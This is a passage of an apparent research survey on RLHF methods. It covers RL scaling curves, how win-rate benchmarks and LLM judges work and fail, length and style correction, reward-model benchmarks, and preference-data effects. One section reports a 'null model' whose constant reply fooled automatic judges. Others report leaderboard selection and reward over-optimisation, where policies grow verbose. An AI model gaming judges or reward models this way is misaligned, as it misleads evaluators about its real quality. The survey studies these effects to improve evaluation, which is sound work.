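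Among the algorithmic choices, the loss had one of the clearest effects on the ceiling, which was much higher with CISPO or GSPO than with DAPO's clipped loss. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the disagreement between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The methods for normalising advantages and averaging the loss over tokens mostly affected efficiency. The paper lists prompt selection among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in its own test the ceiling rose when the team dropped prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time.

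The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the versions' ceilings were all within 0.02 of one another, the margin of error the team had estimated from three repeats of ScaleRL. Going back to DAPO's loss only made training less efficient. Removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it hurt a larger one. A fix that adds 9 points to a weak recipe may therefore add nothing to a good one, and improvements that separate papers report over plain GRPO cannot simply be added up. The 0.52 and 0.61 also come from much shorter runs, because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

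Clipping settings mattered here as well. DAPO's ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit, while CISPO did about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO did poorly with clipping limits the size its developers had published and needed limits about ten times as wide. Li's study also tested CISPO, but it limited ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, and accuracy fell to 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion. Those narrow limits are a plausible reason that CISPO, the loss Khatri and colleagues recommend, failed in Li's study, though the models and code differed too.

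### Can a short run predict a long one?

If the curve is reliable, researchers can choose between methods by estimating each one's ceiling from a short run. ScaleRL's longest run supports this, because a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted to the same data predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 1.0, although the actual rate was levelling off at about 0.65.

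Later work found the ceiling harder to estimate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 200 updates, fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to 350 updates. Over the first 200 updates, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, so it was impossible to tell which would hold later. Beyond 200 updates, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The forecasts were good for mathematics but unreliable for coding and planning.

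*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used the straight line for a similar reason. Its runs stopped well before the plateau, so many different ceilings fitted the data about equally well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which trained a model to prove theorems, had more stable fits, and its estimated ceiling changed by only 1.1% when half of the data points were randomly left out. This shows that the fit is not sensitive to individual measurements, but the true ceiling remains unobserved.

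*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling laws outside language models and reached more sceptical conclusions. It trained agents in the game environment Craftax and checked its predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best result for each budget did not follow a single law throughout training, and the paper argues that no such laws hold for arbitrary environments.

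### From mathematics to human preferences

Both ScaleRL and OXRL measured success by whether a final answer was correct. Some of their findings should also apply to preference training, because noise between seeds and unequal tuning distort any comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found the same main difference between losses in instruction following as in mathematics. Improvements to the algorithm can carry over too. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) introduced a new baseline for policy gradients on tasks with checkable answers, then used it with a learned reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The new baseline beat RLOO's on all three chat benchmarks, though only the method's developers have reported this.

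The best settings are less likely to carry over from one kind of task to another. For the 4-billion-parameter model of Mahadik and colleagues, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best one for a group of fixed tests that included GSM8K. A ranking of algorithms tuned for mathematics could therefore change once each is tuned for conversation. The effects of training on other tasks are also hard to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

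The ceiling is the hardest part to transfer to learned reward models, because their scores can rise without any real gain. Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write increasingly long answers, and that the policy's benchmark score changed substantially when the evaluation controlled for style. The S-shaped curve can only rise, so under over-optimisation it could fit a reward model's scores perfectly but fail to show when people start to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

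## Benchmarks and judges: what a win rate measures

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for open-ended requests most researchers report a win rate. The win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline and the judge as well as on the model. The ranking of two methods can reverse when a researcher changes the judge or corrects for response length, and some published leads are smaller than the measurement error.

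### From judgements to scores

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, chosen to represent what people asked an early public chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains the scoring. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on four prompts give a win rate of 40%. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

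Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge first writes its own answer, then reasons about the two responses and grades them on a five-point scale. The judge grades each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A Bradley–Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 judgements into a win rate.

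Chatbot Arena, which grew out of research at Berkeley and opened in 2023, ranks models by human votes. It was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. A Bradley–Terry model fits one score per model to all the votes, so two models can be compared even if no visitor has compared them directly. On the site's scale, which resembles the one used for chess ratings, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

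Developers of automatic benchmarks often check them against Arena's rankings. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval and Arena across 38 models, but those models ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo. When Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models, the correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena was 0.81. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may still be unable to separate two models trained from the same checkpoint with different variants of DPO.

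### What judges favour

Judge models tend to prefer long answers, as many reward models do. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise, 50% with no instruction about length and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

GPT-4 judges also often favour whichever response comes first, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. If a judge picked the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always came second would score 40% instead of 50%. Randomising the order or judging each pair in both orders removes this bias from the average, though individual verdicts remain less reliable.

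To study style, Feuer and colleagues had four judge models grade several chatbots on five qualities as well as overall. The style grade correlated 0.999 with the overall grade, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. But each judge gave all its grades together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style grade rather than the other way round.

Their editing experiment is better evidence. They took one model's Arena-Hard answers, changed every answer in the same way and had GPT-4o mini judge the results:

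| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The edits differed in size, since one false fact can leave most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, few users would consider brevity a worse fault than a false claim. Human judges have similar weaknesses. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compared crowdworkers, experts and language models as judges of deliberately flawed answers and found a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors.

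A preference for good style can be reasonable. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so a method that improves tone may be working as intended. But it is misleading to present that gain as better reasoning or accuracy.

Judges may also favour their own answers. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also scored three other models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and subtracting this general leniency leaves about 6 points of apparent self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the five models in the same order. Self-preference of this size matters little between models of very different quality, but it could easily decide a comparison between two similar training methods. All these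 measurements used judges from 2023 and 2024, and the effects may differ in size for newer judges.

### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The calculation has three steps:

1. The judge compares the answers to all 805 prompts as usual.
2. A logistic regression fits the judge's verdicts with the formula P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · h). Here θ describes the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length and s its standard deviation, φ is the effect of length, and ψ · h accounts for how hard the prompt is.
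3. The software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of winning on each prompt and takes the average.

If θ = −1 and φ = 0.6 (invented values) and we ignore the prompt term, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 37% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 27% of the time. Because tanh levels off, extreme differences in length affect the win rate only slightly more than large ones.

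Correcting for length can reverse the order of two methods. In the tests by Yang and colleagues with the undamaged reference model, DPO had a raw win rate of 24.6% and SimPO 23.5%. SimPO's answers were about 5% shorter, and after the correction it led by 25.9% to 25.1%. Larger reversals occurred on the public leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO, with each answer chosen as the best of 16 responses, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (34.9% to 29.0%) but a lower corrected one (30.0% to 40.4%). The Mistral model's answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's.

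Length still affects the corrected score, though less than the raw one. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% under the three instructions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the target length moved one Llama 3 model's corrected score between 23% and 29%. The correction can also be manipulated. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and gave a corrected rate of 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced this to 12.2%.

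Arena's version, called style control, also covers formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(score_A − score_B + Σ γ · z)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, divided by their total and then rescaled. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates each γ and the models' scores together from all the votes, so the scores exclude whatever the style features explain.

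In LMSYS's style-control analysis, length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times the next largest, 0.031 for lists. A length advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure would raise the probability of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, in which case controlling for length removes part of a real improvement.

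Any such correction covers only the features its designers thought to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone in 2025. The effects of style also vary by task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena returned the search ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

### A constant answer that beat real models

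Zheng and colleagues tested how far an automatic judge could be misled by building a "null model" that gives the same uninformative reply to every prompt. The reply exploited the way the judge reads its evaluation form. They developed it without using the benchmarks' prompts, yet it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The best verified results from real models at the time were 57.5% and 82.6, respectively. The null model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.9%, so the length correction added almost 10 points because the reply was short.

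Replies that only praised themselves or asked for a high grade won less than 1% of the time. The test deliberately attacked one judge model from 2023, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce the same trick. But a high score is not enough to show that a model is good unless someone also reads its answers.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Human voters would reject the null model, but a developer can still choose a model that suits voters' tastes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies tested many unreleased models under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

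The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also simulated the advantage of private testing, but their estimates are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

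Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped. Arena said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer.

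The overlap is real, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The published intervals extended about 21 points on either side. If they are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points too high, enough to make it appear to win 53% of contests against an equal. This error shrinks with more votes, which is consistent with Arena's lower estimate.

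Even with fresh votes, a developer still gains an advantage by choosing a variant that suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the Llama 4 episode shows the risk. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower.

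Access to Arena's data can also help. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge and has only 500 prompts, so the gain does not reliably show how people would vote. The result is still direct evidence that training on similar prompts can double an Arena-Hard score without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

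Willison criticised Arena's first replies for ignoring the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how much selection had taken place. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the confidence intervals, and treats models with overlapping ranges as tied.

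### How large a lead has to be

Sampling error alone can exceed the difference between two methods. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If each comparison is scored as a win or a loss, a 25% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.25 · 0.75/805) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. AlpacaEval's judge outputs probabilities instead, so the true standard error is somewhat smaller.

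Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper on the conditional equivalence of DPO and RLHF introduced constrained preference optimisation (CPO), the variant with a required margin. CPO's raw win rate was 25.15%, compared with 24.60% for DPO. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for CPO's 0.55-point lead would run from −3.7 to 4.8 points.

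A paired test is more precise because both models answered the same prompts. On some prompts both models beat the baseline and on others both lose to it, so only prompts with different results help to separate them. Suppose CPO alone beats the baseline on 52 prompts and DPO alone does so on 48. CPO's lead is 4 prompts, or 0.5 points, and its standard error is √100/805, or 1.2 points. With win-or-lose verdicts, a net lead of four or five prompts cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if the models had the same result on every other prompt. A paired test on the judge's probabilities could be more sensitive, but Yang and colleagues give no interval for AlpacaEval.

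CPO's other leads over DPO are larger, at 1.5 points after length correction and 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. The published intervals imply that the Arena-Hard lead is a little over two standard errors.

Even a perfect paired test compares only two particular sets of weights, so it ignores variation between training runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing one run of each method adds a standard error of 1.4 points to the difference. Reducing this error requires more training runs rather than more prompts.

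The choice of settings can matter more than either source of noise. Yang and colleagues tried seven values of γ, the number that controls CPO's margin, and the raw AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 20.5% to 28.4%. The value they used in the main comparison scored highest on that benchmark. The original judge was no longer available, so they used GPT-4.1 for this test. At the chosen γ, the length-controlled win rate was 34.0%, compared with 26.6% in the main results. The new judge may not account for the whole difference, because the answers were also shorter on average, but a gap of 7 points shows why scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable.

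### One model as labeller and judge

Suppose a judge model overrates bulleted lists. If it labels the training pairs, the policy learns to write more lists. If the same model then judges the policy, it counts the lists as an improvement. A different model from the same family may share the bias.

In an experiment by Xia and colleagues with biased AI labels, the policy trained only on target labels led by 9.8 points when the labeller was also the judge, but by only 5.3 points when the judge came from another company. Almost half of the lead therefore depended on the choice of judge, though some of the difference may be because the second judge was less sensitive to quality.

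Using the same model to label preferences and judge answers does less harm when the methods being compared learn from the same labels to the same extent. Noukhovitch and colleagues used GPT-4o for both in their chatbot experiment. This may have inflated the improvement over SFT, but there is little reason to think it favoured synchronous or asynchronous training. It is more likely to distort a comparison of online and offline methods, because the online policy can optimise harder for the labeller's preferences. A judge from another model family is an easy check, although models from different companies can still share a preference for length or confident prose. Human judgments are needed to find out whether people share that preference.

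### What a win rate leaves out

In the editing experiment by Feuer and colleagues, long answers with a factual error received more than twice the preference score of short, accurate ones on Arena-Hard. Answers kept 87% of their original score when an important fact was made false, but only 37% when a model shortened them under instructions not to change or remove any factual claim.

Training can produce a similar split. For example, online DPO on chat prompts alone made Lanchantin and colleagues' model worse at mathematics. More generally, Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have known answers. Arena-Hard's correlations with them were 0.51 and 0.40. The gap is wide, although eight models are too few for precise estimates.

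Most models received nearly identical safety grades on Arena-Hard's ordinary requests, so a model could become more willing to help with dangerous requests and keep the same win rate. Detecting this change requires prompts written to test safety.

A standard win rate does not measure diversity, because the judge sees only one response from each policy to each prompt. A policy that writes the same plot every time it is asked for a short story can have a higher win rate than one that varies its plots, if the repeated story is good. A researcher would notice the repetition only by sampling several responses to the same prompt.

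## Whether a better reward model gives a better trained model

Developers usually choose among reward models by checking how often each one agrees with known preferences and using the most accurate, because training a policy with every candidate would take a full RLHF run for each one. This accuracy predicts well how a reward model will do in best-of-n sampling, but it predicts much less well how good a policy will be after training on the model's scores.

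### Accuracy on held-out pairs

RewardBench, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, became the most widely used test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. The four categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). In a coding pair, for example, one response is a correct program and the other has a bug.

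Leading reward models soon scored above 90% on RewardBench, which made them hard to tell apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that got each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the correct response 73% of the time. On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has already been trained on them.

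RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model's scores differ less among correct answers than between correct and wrong ones. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5, it ranks them correctly but loses points because the gap between "red" and "green", which are both correct, is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown".

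### Training with the top scorers

Frick and colleagues tested whether RewardBench predicts training results. Nine popular, high-scoring reward models each graded the same 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, using the same ranks for every reward model. They then used offline DPO to train nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labelled the data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these policies.

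Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the policy's Arena score from 1,178 to 1,216, equivalent to winning about 55% of contests against the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). Among the nine, policies trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to have lower Arena scores.

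All nine reward models already did well on RewardBench, so the differences between them were small and could partly reflect how closely their developers had tuned them to it. The result is therefore not a reason to prefer reward models with low scores. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of such tuning, since scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for public reward models than for ones the team had trained itself. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also warns about optimising for a single benchmark, and reports that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning.

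Frick and colleagues proposed a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which measures accuracy on 16,038 Arena votes and on responses with checkable answers. Its results had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' Arena scores. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They had also compared many measures against the same nine results, which makes the best one look better than it is.

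Later measures have improved on plain accuracy but still don't reliably predict how well the trained model will perform. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few help. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a closer match with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

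### Selecting responses and training on them

The experiments for RewardBench 2 compared the two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each question from seven tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO. Before PPO, that model scored 54.1. The table shows five of the 17. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable.

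| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu SFT, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu SFT, Tülu data, trained too hard | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu SFT, Tülu data with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

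The reward model in the top row was the best of the 17 by benchmark score and at picking responses, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different lineages. PPO worked best when both came from the same post-trained model. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base, so a difference in post-training alone was enough to make PPO less effective. PPO also did worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, as in the third row. Other benchmarks were no better at predicting which reward models would fail.

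*R-Align* (2026) found an equally sharp contrast between two generative reward models with similar benchmark scores. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B as its reward model, but its average test score collapsed with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The successful reward model came from the same family as the policy, which fits the lineage explanation, but two reward models are too few to rule out other explanations.

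The reward model and the policy do not always need to share a lineage. In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues built a reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and used it to train a policy built on a Qwen3 base model. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 70 to 91. They took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Malik's finding comes from one policy and three reward models built from Llama Instruct, so it is a good reason to test a borrowed reward model before a long run, but not a general rule.

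### Accuracy without spread

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt. If the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

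The time needed to achieve a given gain is provably at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest. The variance also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

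Suppose reward models A and B rank four responses in the same, correct order, but B's scores are much closer together:

| Response | A's score | B's score | A: distance from mean | B: distance from mean | GRPO advantage, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | 2.485 | −1.5 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| Third | 2 | 2.495 | −0.5 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| Second | 3 | 2.505 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| Best | 4 | 2.515 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 1.34 |

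Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%. An algorithm that uses the distance from the mean, such as Dr. GRPO, makes updates 100 times smaller with B than with A. The KL penalty creates a further gap that more training would not close. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the best response against the worst by about ten trillion under A, but by only 1.35 under B.

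GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so both reward models produce the same advantages. This helps if B's small gaps reflect real differences in quality. But if punctuation alone can shift a score by 0.01, it can reorder B's responses, and GRPO turns the mistaken order into a full-sized update. The same shift would hardly affect A. Dividing also cannot correct uneven gaps. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 3 give advantages of −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, so the policy learns almost nothing about the order of the lower three.

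To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard. They built a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. The gold score rose more slowly with this reward model than with learned ones that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Early in training, a learned reward model even worked better than ArmoRM. But with longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so their advantage was mainly speed.

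Across six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score after half a pass through the training prompts, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41 with a smaller policy and to 0.26 when the policy's SFT data matched the reward models' data, which left less variation among the reward models. The low-variance reward model was also artificial and was tested only with RLOO. GRPO's division within each prompt would largely undo the change that lowered its variance.

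### Where improvement levels off

In Malik's PPO experiments, nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on suitable prompts scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. The nine policies trained with them all finished with scores between 59.5 and 60.7. Better reward models improved the policy up to a point, after which higher benchmark scores made almost no difference. Ivison and colleagues saw similar saturation in 2024.

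Part of this plateau may come from the evaluation. A policy's knowledge and ability limit its scores on fixed tests, however good its reward model is. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so if a reward model led to a collapse later in training, that would not have lowered the reported score.

Wang and colleagues found that better reward models still helped. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same data, and RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard score after style control. It also raised the policy's accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 3 points compared with the smallest reward model, although the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. Coding results differed by less than a point.

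They still considered RewardBench an imperfect guide, because once a reward model scored above 90%, its resistance to exploitation mattered more than another point of accuracy. Their smaller reward models were more sensitive to style, which made them easier to exploit. A near-perfect benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good enough, particularly for open-ended conversation or long training runs. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA moved to a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters that compares every pair of responses to a prompt, but still adjusted the rewards for length.

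### The reward model as a confound

A published result for PPO can depend heavily on the reward model used, as Malik's experiments show. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B scored 60.3 on the same tests. PPO scored 60.4 with the Tülu-based reward model in the second row of the table, which would suggest that the two algorithms are equally good. But it scored 54.5 with the Llama-based reward model in the top row, which would suggest that DPO is far better.

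The value of a training technique can change in the same way. Wang and colleagues averaged the loss within each response and limited extreme rewards, which kept training with their 7-billion-parameter reward model stable for 950 steps instead of 350. The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without these measures or a KL penalty, and the simpler recipe scored slightly higher, 91.0 to 90.0.

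The same confound affects comparisons of online and offline DPO, because a strong outside judge gives the online policy information that the offline dataset lacks. Using one labeller for every method, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, removes this difference. Researchers should also report how many judgements each method used, since an online run may use 100,000 while the offline dataset contains 10,000.

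A gold reward model gives tighter control. If every reward model used in training learns only from the gold model's labels, as in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, no method receives outside information. But the gold model has its own biases, so a method may win only because it suits them. Repeating the experiment with a second gold model, as Razin and colleagues did for their variance experiment, partly checks for this.

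In a crossed design, researchers run every algorithm with every reward model. Razin and colleagues did this with RLOO and GRPO, although their aim was to compare reward models. The table shows the gain in gold score for three policies with about a billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The number after each reward model's name is its RewardBench score.

| Reward model | Pythia SFT: RLOO | Pythia SFT: GRPO | Llama SFT: RLOO | Llama SFT: GRPO | Llama Instruct: RLOO | Llama Instruct: GRPO |
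|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.131 | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.274 | 0.279 | 0.101 | 0.140 |

With every reward model, RLOO did better than GRPO on the Pythia policy and worse on Llama Instruct. On the Llama SFT policy, RLOO had a clear lead with RM-Tulu-V2-8B, but the differences with the other three reward models were within the noise. A researcher who had only RM-Tulu-V2-8B would have reported that RLOO was the better algorithm for this policy, and testing a second reward model would have cast doubt on that.

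## Preference data, prompts and starting models as causes of measured differences

Two papers can both report a score for DPO but use different preference pairs, prompts and starting models. Changing any one of these can move a benchmark score more than switching from DPO to PPO does.

### One model and fourteen datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) varied these causes one at a time. It started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and tested every trained version on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across these six skills.

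The first experiments used DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The average score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored by GPT-4. The low average with the Arena votes was mostly due to the safety score, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1. If safety had stayed at 91.8, the average would have been 57.2. Without the two Arena datasets, the averages range from 56.2 to 61.0.

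The team then ran DPO and PPO on the same five datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. DPO trained on these pairs directly, while PPO used them to train its reward model.

| Dataset | Who judged | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | visitors to the site | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | voters on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
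| Nectar | a language model | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset made a larger difference: under DPO, scores for any two datasets differed by 2.9 points on average, about four times as much. DPO with UltraFeedback also beat PPO with any of the other four datasets. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from the Arena data, where it lowered safety scores less than DPO did.

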